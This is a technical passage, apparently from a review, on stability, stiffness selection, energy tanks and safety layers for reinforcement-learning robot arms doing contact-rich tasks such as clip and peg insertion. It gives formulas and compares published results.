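Many admittance controllers give the hand a virtual mass, so its velocity changes gradually when the force changes. Henshaw (2026) proves in *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* that such a controller is stable in contact if it updates continuously. A real controller updates at intervals, and Henshaw notes that its virtual mass must then exceed a minimum that depends on the contact stiffness and the update period.

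For the velocity law, it is possible to estimate this minimum by adding a virtual mass M to the earlier calculation. If the program calculates the damping force from the new velocity on each pass, the hand is stable when

M > K·T²/4 − T/(2·k_f)

When M is zero, this reduces to the earlier condition that g stay below 2. On the example surface, the controller needs no virtual mass at 1,000 or 100 hertz, but about 460 kilograms at 5 hertz.

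Damping has a maximum instead. Jammot and Özdil (2026), in *ImpedanceMimic*, trained simulated human bodies to reproduce recorded movements, with a spring and damper at each joint. If a joint moves an inertia I and the program updates every h seconds, the damping has to stay below

2·I/h

On each update, the damper changes the joint's velocity by a fraction k_d·h/I, where k_d is the damping. If this fraction exceeds 2, the velocity reverses and grows, just as the contact force does when g exceeds 2. Jammot and Özdil tested the limit on a simulated hinged rod that swung into a soft floor. Their formula gave a maximum damping of 20 newton-metre-seconds per radian, and policies with fixed damping above this value reproduced both the motion and the contact force poorly.

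The same formula applies to a hand that moves along a line, with mass in place of inertia. For an effective mass of 3 kilograms, the maximum damping is 6,000 newton-seconds per metre at 1,000 hertz, 600 at 100 hertz and 30 at 5 hertz. The impedance controller described earlier has a damping of 60, so it would be unstable at the agent's rate.

The maximum stable damping falls when the joint has less mass to move. In the simulations of Jammot and Özdil, the ankle moves most of the body when the leg is standing but only the foot when it is swinging, and the standard ankle damping exceeded the maximum throughout the swing. A robot arm also has less mass to move after it puts down a heavy part, so the designer has to choose a damping that is stable with an empty gripper.

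Hejrati and Mattila (2025), in *Desired Impedance Allocation for Robotic Systems*, measured the effect of virtual mass on a real seven-jointed powered arm that a person wears. The controller updated every millisecond. The arm pushed against a wall simulated in software, and they made the wall stiffer until the arm began to bounce slightly. The bouncing began at a wall stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre with no virtual mass, and at 10,000 with 19 kilograms of it. They describe the gain as 70%, but by their own figures the stiffness more than tripled.

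The added mass made the arm follow its planned path less accurately. In a separate test with 2, 5 and 10 kilograms, the arm also oscillated more and took longer to settle at the heaviest setting. An arm that behaves as if it were heavier can also hit harder. The undamped spring formula gives a peak force of about 49 newtons for 19 kilograms hitting the example surface at 5 centimetres per second, compared with 19 newtons for 3 kilograms.

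The result without virtual mass tests the condition on g. The arm had a simulated damping of 80 newton-seconds per metre, so g would reach 2 only at a wall stiffness of 160,000 newtons per metre, but the real limit was more than 50 times lower. By the delay formula, that limit corresponds to a total lag of about 42 milliseconds, much of which could plausibly come from the arm's cables, gears and tendons. A high update rate is therefore necessary for stability but far from sufficient, and a designer who relies only on the condition on g may greatly overestimate the safe stiffness.

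### Why a slow agent learns more easily

A five-second attempt contains 25 decisions at 5 hertz and 5,000 at 1,000 hertz. The agent in the clip experiment received its reward only at the end, so it had to learn which earlier decisions had led to success. A basic update passes information about the reward back by one decision. Vecerik and colleagues sped this up by adding updates that span several decisions, but at 1,000 hertz the information would have had to pass back through 200 times as many decisions.

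The discount factor has to change with the rate as well. It was 0.95 in the 2018 experiments, so a reward 25 decisions away kept about 28% of its value. At the same factor, a reward 5,000 decisions away would keep almost none. Raising the factor to about 0.99974 would restore the 28%. But a decision that lasts one millisecond has almost no effect on the outcome, so errors in the agent's reward predictions can easily hide the difference between a good action and a bad one.

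Random exploration also works less well at high rates. Suppose the agent adds velocity noise with a typical size of 1 centimetre per second and draws a new value for every action. At 5 hertz, each value moves the hand about 2 millimetres, and the movements add up to about 4.5 millimetres over one second. At 1,000 hertz, successive values mostly cancel, and the hand moves only 0.3 millimetres in the same time. The agent could use noise that persists over many actions, but it would then in effect explore at a lower rate.

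Training an agent that decides more often also takes more computing. The 2018 agent made 40 learning updates for every decision. The computer could not keep up during an attempt, so Vecerik and colleagues ran the updates after each attempt. Twenty minutes of interaction gave 6,000 decisions and 240,000 updates. At 1,000 hertz, the same time would give 1.2 million decisions and, at the same ratio, require 48 million updates.

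Computation time is a weaker reason to run the agent slowly, at least when its network is small. The 2018 agent needed only about 260,000 multiplications to choose an action, so an ordinary processor could choose 1,000 actions a second. Processing camera images takes longer. In *A comparison of visual representations for real-world reinforcement learning* (Sutter, Hartmann and Coros, 2025), for example, one policy combined the views of two depth cameras into a grid of 100,000 cells around the gripper before each decision.

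The 2018 agent worked quickly even though it made only about five decisions per second. With the socket in a fixed place, the trained agent inserted the clip in about 3.2 seconds, or 16 decisions, while the human demonstrator took 7.3 seconds.

There is little direct evidence that slower agents learn better, because the insertion experiments did not compare action rates. Jammot and Özdil compared them in simulation, with a policy that commanded joint torques directly. Its average joint-angle error was 4.48 degrees at 100 actions per second and 4.55 degrees at 500, so acting faster neither helped nor did much harm. However, their standard training used two billion simulated steps, and a real arm that learns from a few thousand decisions can waste far fewer of them.

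### Rates in published systems

The table compares the rates of five robot systems and one simulation. SERL is the package with fixed limits on the contact force, and *SHaRe-RL* is the one with adaptive limits.

| System | Policy | Controller beneath it | Updates per policy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecerik and colleagues, 2017 | 5 Hz | Velocity law with force feedback, 1,000 Hz | 200 |
| Vecerik and colleagues, 2018 | 5 Hz | Velocity law with force feedback, 100 Hz | 20 |
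| SERL | 10 Hz | Impedance control with clipping, 1,000 Hz | 100 |
| *SHaRe-RL* | 10 Hz | Impedance control with an adaptive force limit, 500 Hz | 50 |
| Sutter and colleagues | 10 Hz | Impedance control with clipping, 100 Hz | 10 |
| Jammot and Özdil, in simulation | 100 Hz | Spring and damper at each joint, 500 Hz | 5 |

The policies on real arms act at similar rates, but the update rates of the controllers beneath them differ by a factor of ten. The number of controller updates per policy action is a poor measure of safety, because the controller's stability depends on its own update period, its delays and the stiffness of the contact.

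The 2018 layer ran at a tenth of its predecessor's rate. With the running example's constants, a 100-hertz layer would overshoot its force ceiling by 25%. The 2018 layer's actual margin is unknown because Vecerik and colleagues give neither the compliance parameter nor the stiffness of the parts. A flexible plastic clip lowers the contact stiffness, which would reduce the overshoot. At 10,000 newtons per metre, g would be 0.25 and the force would rise smoothly.

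Sutter and colleagues also used 100 hertz, to pick up boxes with a vacuum gripper on a UR5e arm. Their task was more forgiving, since a suction cup is soft and some of the boxes dented easily. Their controller also clips the spring force, and this limit holds between updates. The velocity law depends much more on its rate, because it cannot respond to a contact until the next force reading. The 100-hertz program in Sutter and colleagues' system also ran above a lower-level loop, sending the desired force to the robot's own software, which converted it into joint torques.

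A designer can base the layer's rate on the task. The permitted steady force and the highest commanded speed determine k_f, and the stiffest likely contact determines K. In the running example, keeping g at 0.2 or below, a tenth of its limit, requires at least 625 updates a second.

The layer should also settle well before the agent's next decision. At 1,000 hertz on the example surface, the force comes within 5% of its final value in about 23 milliseconds and stays nearly constant for the rest of the 200 milliseconds between decisions. The joint torques the agent reads next therefore reflect its command rather than a passing vibration. On soft foam, the force is still rising when the agent acts again, but slowly enough for the agent to respond.

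### Could a fast learned reflex replace the layer?

A small network can run at 1,000 hertz, so a designer could replace the fixed layer with a second, fast policy trained to handle contact. This policy might do some things better. The velocity law yields the same amount to a 15-newton force whether the prong is about to snap into place or is jammed, but a network that receives the last few dozen force readings could learn to distinguish the two cases.

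But a learned reflex has to meet the same stability condition as a fixed law, and it is harder to check. The network's equivalent of k_f is the change in its velocity output per newton of change in its force input, which can differ from one state to the next. On the example surface at 1,000 hertz, this ratio has to stay below 0.04 metres per second per newton in every state the robot may reach. An untrained network may also respond in the wrong direction and speed up when the housing pushes back. If the reflex learns by trial and error, it makes such mistakes during contact, when the robot most needs protection.

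A policy that commands torques directly has to learn how to correct small deviations, and simulations by Jammot and Özdil offer some evidence of how well it does so. With a fixed spring and damper beneath the policy, the average joint-angle error was 2.91 degrees, and when the policy could also adjust the spring and damper, it was 2.28. The torque policy's error stayed near 4.5 degrees, even when it acted as often as the spring and damper updated. But it matched the recorded vertical contact forces slightly better than either alternative.

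Jammot and Özdil then delayed each policy's observations by 20 milliseconds without retraining it. The survival rate, which falls when the simulated body collapses early, stayed at 93.5% for the policy with an adjustable spring and damper but fell to 3.3% for the torque policy. With a fixed spring and damper, it was 65.6%, or between 84% and 89% when the simulation used a more stable numerical method. The lower loop in each spring-and-damper system still received current readings, so the test shows the value of a fast loop with up-to-date measurements, but not that a learned loop with the same measurements would fail. The task was human movement, mostly walking, running and jumping, and none involved fitting parts together.

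A fast reflex can be programmed instead of learned. Haninger and colleagues wrote one that set the commanded velocity to zero as soon as it detected a collision, then let normal force control continue. On a robot with a 6.3-kilogram payload, the reflex lowered the peak force from 44 to 36 newtons. It helped little when they had already tuned the controller to respond strongly to changes in force, because almost no overshoot remained.

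A designer can also place a learned reflex above the fixed layer. The reflex can learn to recognise a jam and pull back sooner than a 5-hertz agent could, while the layer's force ceiling and speed limits still apply to its commands. The fixed layer filters every correction, which makes the reflex somewhat less responsive, but the force ceiling limits a badly trained reflex just as it limits a badly trained agent.

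## Letting the policy choose its own stiffness

In the controllers described so far, an engineer chooses the spring's stiffness and damping before the robot starts work. In *variable impedance control*, the policy chooses them during the task, along with the motion. Each action contains a target pose and a stiffness, and sometimes a damping as well. The fast controller then computes

F = k_p(s)·(x_d(s) − x) − k_d(s)·v

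where s is the state that the policy observes. Many designs let the policy choose only the stiffness and calculate the damping from it, as k_d = 2ζ·√(k_p·m). Here m is the effective mass and ζ is a constant called the damping ratio, usually between 0.7 and 1. Damping then rises with stiffness.

The controller is still a fixed program, but part of the protection now depends on the policy. With reference clipping, for example, the spring's force ceiling is k_p·Δ. If Δ is 5 millimetres and the policy can choose any stiffness from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre, it can set the ceiling anywhere from 1.5 to 5 newtons, so the engineer can guarantee only that the spring's force won't exceed 5 newtons.

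### Stiff in free motion, soft in contact

Any fixed stiffness is a compromise between accuracy and gentle contact. A policy that varies the stiffness can keep the arm stiff while approaching a part and soft while pressing on it.

Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues made an early comparison in *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019), training simulated arms with several kinds of action, including joint torques, joint positions, and hand poses with fixed or variable stiffness. When wiping a table of unknown height, the policies that set the hand's stiffness learned fastest and scored highest. Those policies pressed with 28 newtons on average, below the arm's limit of 40, while the others either pressed harder or pressed too lightly to clean the table. A real arm then wiped a whiteboard successfully in 8 of 10 trials without retraining. In one of the failures, it moved abruptly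 and triggered a separate safety stop.

Variable stiffness was less useful for opening a door. A policy with a fixed medium stiffness learned faster because the engineers had already picked a suitable value, and both methods eventually reached similar success rates.

Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019), in *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks*, trained a one-legged robot to hop. The policy set the stiffness to its minimum just before landing and raised it sharply to push off. It lost less jumping height than any fixed-stiffness policy when moved from simulation to the real robot.

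The best recent evidence comes from tests on real arms in *VIDP* (Khalil, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a policy on human demonstrations recorded without force sensors. Their program inferred stiffness from how much the demonstrations varied, setting it high where people followed nearly the same path and low where their paths differed. They compared this policy with the same kind of policy at two fixed stiffnesses, using 20 attempts per task.

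| Task | Variable stiffness | Fixed, 1,200 N/m | Fixed, 400 N/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg into a hole | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Stretching a band over a pulley | 70% | 35% | 40% |
| Routing a cable round three hooks | 75% | 0% | 60% |

The stiff setting matched variable stiffness on the peg, but with substantially higher peak forces, and it failed on every cable. The soft setting handled the cable fairly well but could not align the peg. Khalil and colleagues did not test a fixed stiffness between 400 and 1,200, which might have closed some of the gap with variable stiffness.

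### Soft springs with distant targets

A policy that chooses a low stiffness can still press hard by setting a distant target, so *SHaRe-RL*'s warning about such targets applies here too. A stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre with a target 2 centimetres away produces a force of 20 newtons, and so does 100 newtons per metre with a target 20 centimetres away. While the hand is held still, the two are indistinguishable, and a reward based on force or task success does not favour either.

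The stiff and soft springs differ if the obstacle gives way. A spring that pulls with force F stores energy F²/(2·k_p), so at the same force the softer spring stores more. In this example, the stiff spring stores 0.2 joules and the soft one 2 joules. Without damping, a hand with an effective mass of 3 kilograms would reach about 0.4 metres per second with the stiff spring and 1.2 with the soft one.

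Bogdanovic and colleagues saw their policy do this. To push off from the ground, it combined low stiffness with targets far from the leg's actual path. They added a penalty to the reward:

−c·‖q_target(t) − q(t+1)‖²

where q_target(t) is the joint position that the policy asks for, q(t+1) is the position the joint reaches one step later, and c is a positive constant. The policy pays nothing for a target that the joint reaches, however far it has to move, and pays only for the distance left over. After retraining, the targets stayed close to the leg's real path and the policy produced force by raising stiffness instead.

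The same penalty had almost no effect on policies with fixed stiffness, because they can only change the contact force by moving the target. The penalty also makes distant targets only less likely, whereas reference clipping rules them out if the engineer sets a maximum stiffness.

### Energy from a changing spring

A spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance x stores ½·k·x². If the policy raises the stiffness by Δk while the spring is stretched, the stored energy rises by

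½·Δk·x²

Raising the stiffness by 1,000 newtons per metre while the spring is stretched 2 centimetres adds 0.2 joules of stored energy, about twice the kinetic energy of a 3-kilogram hand moving at 250 millimetres per second. The motors supply this energy as the spring pulls the hand. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) points out that rotating a spring that is stiffer in one direction than in others also changes the stored energy, even if the hand doesn't move.

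A policy can repeatedly add energy by changing the stiffness. If it sets a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre while the hand swings away from the target and 1,000 while it swings back, each swing is 1.8 times as wide as the one before when there is no damping, but a damping ratio of 0.7 shrinks each swing to about 8% of the last. Runaway oscillation is therefore mainly a danger when damping is weak, or when delays or a wrong estimate of the arm's mass make it weaker than intended.

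Damping does not prevent a jump in force. If the target is 2 centimetres inside a hard surface, raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,300 newtons per metre raises the steady force from 6 to 26 newtons.

The simplest precaution is to test a range of stiffnesses on the real robot and confine the policy to that range. Bogdanovic and colleagues did this and never saw their variable-stiffness policy become unstable. Its gain, the number that sets joint stiffness, went as high as 10, although policies with a fixed gain of 6 or more were unstable on the same robot. The variable policy used high gains only when necessary, such as during push-off, when the leg was carrying the body's weight and could tolerate them. Stability therefore depended on when the policy used high gains, as well as on the permitted range.

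*Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) gives two more direct remedies, limiting how fast the stiffness can rise or how far the spring can stretch. The second is very effective because the added energy grows with the square of the stretch. If a reference clip limits the stretch to 5 millimetres, raising the stiffness by 1,000 newtons per metre adds at most 0.0125 joules, a sixteenth of the earlier figure.

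### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a running total of energy that the controller keeps in software. *A Passivity-based Approach for Variable Stiffness Control with Dynamical Systems* (2023) describes the principle. The controller adds to the total the energy that damping removes from the motion, and subtracts the energy that actions such as stiffening the spring put in. If the tank is empty, the controller does not stiffen the spring. The robot can then add energy at one moment and still be passive overall, although a controller that updates at intervals also needs some physical damping to stay passive.

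A full tank can itself be dangerous, because six joules released at once would accelerate a 3-kilogram hand to 2 metres per second. Designers therefore cap the energy stored in the tank, and some also limit how fast it can leave. With a limit of 0.5 watts, those 6 joules take at least 12 seconds to leave the tank.

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, applied those two limits to a robot that navigated a maze by touch, without a camera. The policy chose sideways steps and two stiffnesses between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. They trained some policies without considering energy and others in episodes that ended whenever the policy used more energy than allowed.

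A policy trained without energy limits reached the maze exit in every simulated test that ignored energy use. Under limits of 6 joules and 0.5 watts, it did worst of all the policies because it kept drawing power too fast. An added filter held the stiffness constant when the energy tank was empty and scaled down the motor torques when the power was too high. With the filter, the same policy finished the maze within both limits. The policies trained with energy budgets of 4 and 8 joules did too, and they used less energy.

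Training with energy limits did not guarantee that policies would stay within those limits when the filter was off. Strict limits also made the task harder to learn. Policies trained with both an 8-joule budget and a 0.7-watt power limit succeeded in only 62% of tests on average, with large differences between training runs. On a real arm, each energy-trained policy succeeded in all three attempts, while the policy trained without energy limits failed one of three because it pressed too hard at a turn. Three attempts per policy are too few to show a difference.

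Passivity also doesn't limit force. The tank in this study records energy only when the hand moves. If a wall holds the hand 3 centimetres short of its target, raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre increases the force from 9 to 30 newtons without draining the tank. The study had a separate force limit of 40 newtons for this reason.

A tank can also run out of energy at a bad time. In a test reported in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (2026), repeated pulses of high stiffness emptied a tank after about 15 seconds, and the controller then made the arm softer than the task required. An arm that has to stiffen for a final push might fail if its tank empties first. The paper's alternative, which needs no tank, continually adjusts the arm's simulated inertia to offset the energy that stiffening adds. It followed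 the whole stiffness profile.

### Certified stiffness schedules

An energy tank corrects the policy's choices as they arrive. Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, instead made sure that the agent never tries an unstable stiffness schedule. They used a stability condition that Kronander and Billard published in 2016. For motion along one line, it requires a positive constant α such that, at every moment,

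k_d ≥ α·m and k_p′ + α·k_d′ ≤ 2α·k_p

where m is the simulated mass and a prime marks a rate of change. If damping is constant, the second inequality becomes k_p′ ≤ 2α·k_p, which limits how fast the stiffness can grow.

The limit depends heavily on α. Kumar and Prakash set it to 0.05 per second, so at constant damping the stiffness can rise by about 10% a second and takes at least 7 seconds to double. With their initial damping of 30 newton-seconds per metre and a simulated mass of 1 kilogram, α could be as high as 30 per second, and the stiffness could then double in about 12 milliseconds. The condition itself therefore allows stiffness to rise quickly when the arm is well damped.

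To explore within the condition, the program does not draw stiffness values at random and discard the bad ones. It draws two random functions of time, p and q, and builds the schedule from their squares:

k_d = α·m + p²

k_p′ = 2α·k_p − α·k_d′ − q²

Squares are never negative, so every draw satisfies both inequalities. The full method does the same with matrices, for three directions at once.

Kumar and Prakash trained a simulated Franka arm to hand an object to a person while avoiding an obstacle. For comparison, they switched the condition off for the part of the movement after the obstacle. The training score kept improving, but the stiffness grew without limit and the hand oscillated. The score depended mostly on accuracy near the obstacle, so it barely reflected these later problems. With the condition on throughout, training stayed stable and a real arm completed the handover.

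The method also scales the schedule down when the motors approach their torque limits, without breaking the stability condition. In five movements on the real arm with torque limits halved, the motors hit the limits in three without the scaling and in none with it.

The guarantee covers only free motion. Kumar and Prakash say the condition ignores external contact, so they cannot apply the method directly to contact-rich tasks. Stability also does not guarantee safety, because a stable arm will still hit a person standing in its path.

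### A permitted range for each task

He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, gave the policy a choice of stiffness but let the controller overrule it. Before each task, an engineer specifies a force limit and a permitted range for the gain that sets stiffness. The policy observes the force limit but not the range. It outputs a small correction to a planned motion, an insertion speed and a requested gain, K_req. The controller then projects the request into the range:

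K = min(max(K_req, K_min), K_max)

The method also limits how fast the gain can change. Projection keeps the gain in the allowed range whatever the policy requests, but different requests can then have the same effect during training. The policy has to learn to avoid high force from a penalty in the reward, so the force limit is not enforced in the way the gain range is.

The gain is an acceleration per unit of displacement, not a stiffness, so for a hand with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, a gain of 1,500 acts like a spring with a stiffness of 4,500 newtons per metre. The permitted ranges were narrow: 1,400 to 1,500, 1,500 to 1,600, and 1,600 to 1,700.

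He and Deng tested the method only in simulation, on a peg that had to go 30 millimetres into a hole tilted by about 17 degrees. An attempt counted as a success only if the peg went in and the force along the hole never exceeded the limit. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the policy succeeded in 85.8% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points. A fixed controller that used the midpoint of the permitted range succeeded in 50.1%.

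Most of that gap probably isn't due to the policy's choice of gain, because the fixed controller also lacked the learned corrections and insertion speed. He and Deng ran two fairer tests on the hardest conditions, where the full policy succeeded about 72% of the time. When they kept the learned motion but fixed the gain at the midpoint of each range, success fell by 14 percentage points. When they replaced the policy's moment-by-moment gain requests with a constant 1,550, but kept the projection to the nearest permitted value, success fell only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

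The policy's response to the force limit is clearer. A looser limit raises the success rate even if the policy does not respond to it, so He and Deng measured the insertion speed the policy commanded. This speed rose by about 14% of the nominal speed for each extra newton of permitted force. It hardly changed in a version of the policy that could not observe the limit. At 6.5 newtons, the strictest limit used in training, the full policy succeeded in 36.9% of attempts and the other version in 3.1%.

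Success stayed above 98% at force limits of 9.25 to 10 newtons, which were above the training range. At a limit of 5.5 newtons, the policy still inserted most of the pegs but exceeded the limit, so success was zero. Success also fell to 14.9% when friction was higher than in training and to 32.5% when the contact was 25% stiffer. The gain stayed within its permitted range in all these failures, so bounding the stiffness did not ensure that the force stayed within its limit.

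### Stiffness chosen by a vision-language model

A robot that handles many kinds of object needs a way to identify the fragile ones. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model for this, a general-purpose AI model that takes in images and text. It uses camera images, the written instruction and force readings to classify the arm as moving freely, approaching, in contact or retreating. About once a second, the vision-language model outputs a stiffness for each of three directions. A second large model, which turns images and instructions into motion, supplies new movements about three times a second.

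Neither model is fast enough to respond to contact, so a 1,000-hertz controller adjusts the stiffness using measured force:

k_p = α·k_model

where k_model is the language model's choice. The factor α is 1 in normal operation and falls to as little as 0.2 when the force is too high. This softens the arm but does not bound the force. If the language model chooses 1,000 newtons per metre, at least 200 remain, and a target 20 centimetres inside a surface still produces 40 newtons.

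Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg and closing a drawer. They stopped an attempt and counted it as a failure if the force exceeded 30 newtons three times in a row. Adding the variable-stiffness system raised the average success rate from 9.86% to 17.29%, and the highest success rate on any task from 54% to 76%. They report significantly fewer force violations but give no counts. The number of violations can't be worked out from the success rates, because an attempt can also fail by running out of time.

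The comparison also doesn't show how much the language model contributed. The original systems used position control with no response to force, so the new system added both a softer controller and the fast force adjustment. A fixed soft spring with the same adjustment might have produced much of the improvement. On a real arm, the system chose stiffnesses of 400 to 600 newtons per metre for wiping a whiteboard and 800 to 1,000 for pushing a 3-kilogram box, and the measured forces stayed within the safe limit in both tasks.

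## How the layer changes what the agent learns

An agent that trains above a safety layer learns how the robot and the layer respond together, which can differ greatly from how the robot would respond alone. The usual formal model of reinforcement learning is a *Markov decision process*. In this model, the current state s and the action a determine the reward r(s, a) and the probability T(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. If g is the layer's rule for turning a requested action into an executed one, the agent faces a different process:

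T_g(s, a, s′) = T(s, g(s, a), s′)

r_g(s, a) = r(s, g(s, a))

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways to train an agent with a safety layer. The designer can treat the layer as part of the environment and leave the learning algorithm unchanged, or treat it as the last step of the policy and calculate the learning signal through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions the best achievable reward is the same either way. The layer can still affect how easily the agent finds a policy that achieves that reward.

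### Requests that lead to the same motion

If the layer caps the hand's speed at 5 centimetres per second, requests for 5, 20 and 100 centimetres per second all produce the same motion in open air and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

It causes trouble for algorithms such as DDPG, the basis of the clip experiment. DDPG changes the policy's output in whichever direction raises Q, the reward that its second network (the critic) predicts. With u = g(s, a) as the executed velocity, the slope is

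dQ/da = (dQ/du)·(dg/da)

Above the cap, requesting a higher velocity doesn't change the executed velocity, so the slope dg/da is zero. An agent that requests 100 centimetres per second therefore gets no indication that 4 would be better.

Markgraf and colleagues show the effect on a simulated four-rotor drone. They trained a critic for one fixed state and let a policy follow the critic's slope for 50 steps. Without a safety layer, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the layer in the environment, the policy's requested actions never entered the safe range, and even the corrected action was not the best one. Calculating the signal through the layer did not help, because the layer's slope is zero in the direction of the correction. According to *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this can leave the optimisation stuck indefinitely.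 In practice the critic is only approximate, and its errors may leave enough slope for the policy to escape.

In the clip experiment's layer, aliasing comes from the limits, not the force law, which gives every request a different velocity in open air and a different steady force in contact. Aliasing is a further reason to cap the agent's request as well as the final velocity. If only the final velocity is capped, nothing in open air discourages the agent from requesting 100 centimetres per second, which leads to 400 newtons in contact.

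### A layer with memory

The formulas above assume that the executed action depends only on the current state and request. An acceleration limit breaks this assumption by making the executed action also depend on the previous velocity. With the limit of 0.5 metres per second squared from the earlier example, a request for 5 centimetres per second moves the hand 10 millimetres in 200 milliseconds if it is already moving at that speed, but only 7.5 millimetres if it starts from rest. If the agent can't observe the velocity, the same observation and action can lead to different results.

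The agent in the clip experiment observed joint velocities, so it could probably account for most of this effect. A force filter that smooths over a few milliseconds also matters little, because old readings have little effect on its output long before the agent's next decision. *SHaRe-RL* gives its policy the two latest readings of pose, velocity and force, partly to compensate for information that the compliant controller hides.

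If a controller clips the spring force but stores the original target, the agent can't tell from the pose, velocity and force how far that target lies below the surface, so it can't predict how long the hand will take to pull away. The designer can add the stored target to the agent's observations or have the controller store the clipped target instead.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort safety layers by how they handle unsafe actions:

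- *Action masking* lets the agent choose only from safe actions. If the actions form a list, the program crosses out the unsafe ones. If they form a continuous range, it can rescale the policy's whole output range to fit the safe range.
- *Action replacement* discards an unsafe action and executes another, either a random safe action or one from a fallback controller.
- *Action projection* executes the safe action closest to the request.

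Reference clipping and a speed cap that preserves direction are both projections, and a collision stop is a replacement. The force law doesn't fit any of these categories, because during contact it changes every command, safe or unsafe.

The choice of correction method affects exploration. Projection sends all unsafe requests to the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries the edge far more often than the interior. Random replacement spreads those attempts over the whole safe range. Rescaling avoids aliasing because each output still produces a different action. For example, a designer who wants a fixed cap of 5 centimetres per second can scale the policy's output to that range instead of clipping it. However, if the safe range changes from state to state, the same output produces different speeds.

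Krasowski and colleagues compared all three on balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five versions of standard learning algorithms, with ten training runs each. All the layers prevented every violation. On the quadrotor, the harder task, replacement gave the highest reward on average and corrected the agent less often than projection. With the SAC algorithm, for example, projection changed 52% of the trained agent's actions and random replacement changed 5%. Rescaling was the best method with TD3 but among the worst with a continuous version of PPO.

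These results may not carry over to insertion. For a quadrotor, staying balanced is both the task and the safe behavior, so the agent has little reason to approach the limits. But an agent that has to snap a clip into place may need nearly all the force its layer allows.

### Which action to store

The program stores what happened at each step so that the agent can learn from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, recommends training the critic on the executed action rather than the requested one, because otherwise the critic credits outcomes to actions the robot never performed. But if the layer is a fixed part of the environment, a request still has a well-defined value, which is the reward that follows when the agent makes that request and the layer handles it.

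The better choice depends on the algorithm. PPO can learn only from actions chosen by its current policy, so training it on an executed action that the policy did not choose violates its assumptions. TD3 and SAC can learn from actions regardless of how they were chosen. The table gives the trained agents' average rewards in the quadrotor tests by Krasowski and colleagues, where values closer to zero are better.

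| Algorithm and layer | Requested action stored | Requested action, with a penalty for corrections | Executed action stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, projection | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| PPO, random replacement | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| TD3, random replacement | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| SAC, projection | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| SAC, random replacement | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

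Storing the executed action hurt PPO in both cases and made little difference to the others. With random replacement, PPO also adapted so poorly that the layer corrected 86% of its actions, compared with 23% when the program stored requests. Without a layer, the same three algorithms scored between −0.86 and −0.90 and violated the limits almost constantly. However, a version of PPO that chose from a short list of actions scored −0.11 without a layer, with no violations in the final tests, which was as good as the best PPO result with a layer.

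If the layer uses the force law, the requested action is the natural one to store with any algorithm. The layer sends 200 different velocities to the arm for each decision of the 2017 agent, so there is no single executed action to store. Once the hand has settled against a surface, the executed velocity is zero whether the agent is pressing with 4 newtons or 20, and only the request differs.

### Penalising corrections

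A penalty for corrections can restore the signal that aliasing removes. A common form is

r′ = r − w·‖a − g(s, a)‖²

where w is a positive constant. The penalty grows as the request moves farther from what the layer allows, so an agent that requests 100 centimetres per second under a cap of 5 again has a reason to request less. Averaged over all five algorithms, the penalty gave the best results in the quadrotor benchmark, even though Krasowski and colleagues used only a simple constant penalty. They warn that in other tasks the agent might learn to satisfy the penalty in some unintended way and neglect the task.

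The force law is such a case. Suppose the agent requests a speed of 3 centimetres per second into a surface to press with 12 newtons. When the hand comes to rest, the layer has cancelled the whole command, and the formula counts all of it as a correction. The agent is then penalised for as long as it presses, even though insertion requires pressing. A designer who combines this penalty with the force law should penalise only requests beyond the speed cap, not the change made by the force term.

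### Dependence on the layer

Because the layer corrects dangerous requests during training, the agent may never learn to avoid them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested this by training simulated drones with and without a safety filter, then flying each policy with and without the filter. The filter predicted the drone's path and made the smallest change that would keep it within set limits. The task was to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with a maximum score of 250. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so an agent that followed the path perfectly would break the limits. Agents trained with the filter also received a penalty for corrections and always started from safe positions. Each row averages five training runs.

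| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, moderate penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Agents trained with a weak penalty did well with the filter but failed almost completely without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on average and lowered the score by less than 2% from the best filtered result. The filter was still needed. Without it, scores at that weight varied much more, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14, and all the policies in the table broke the limits at least some of the time.

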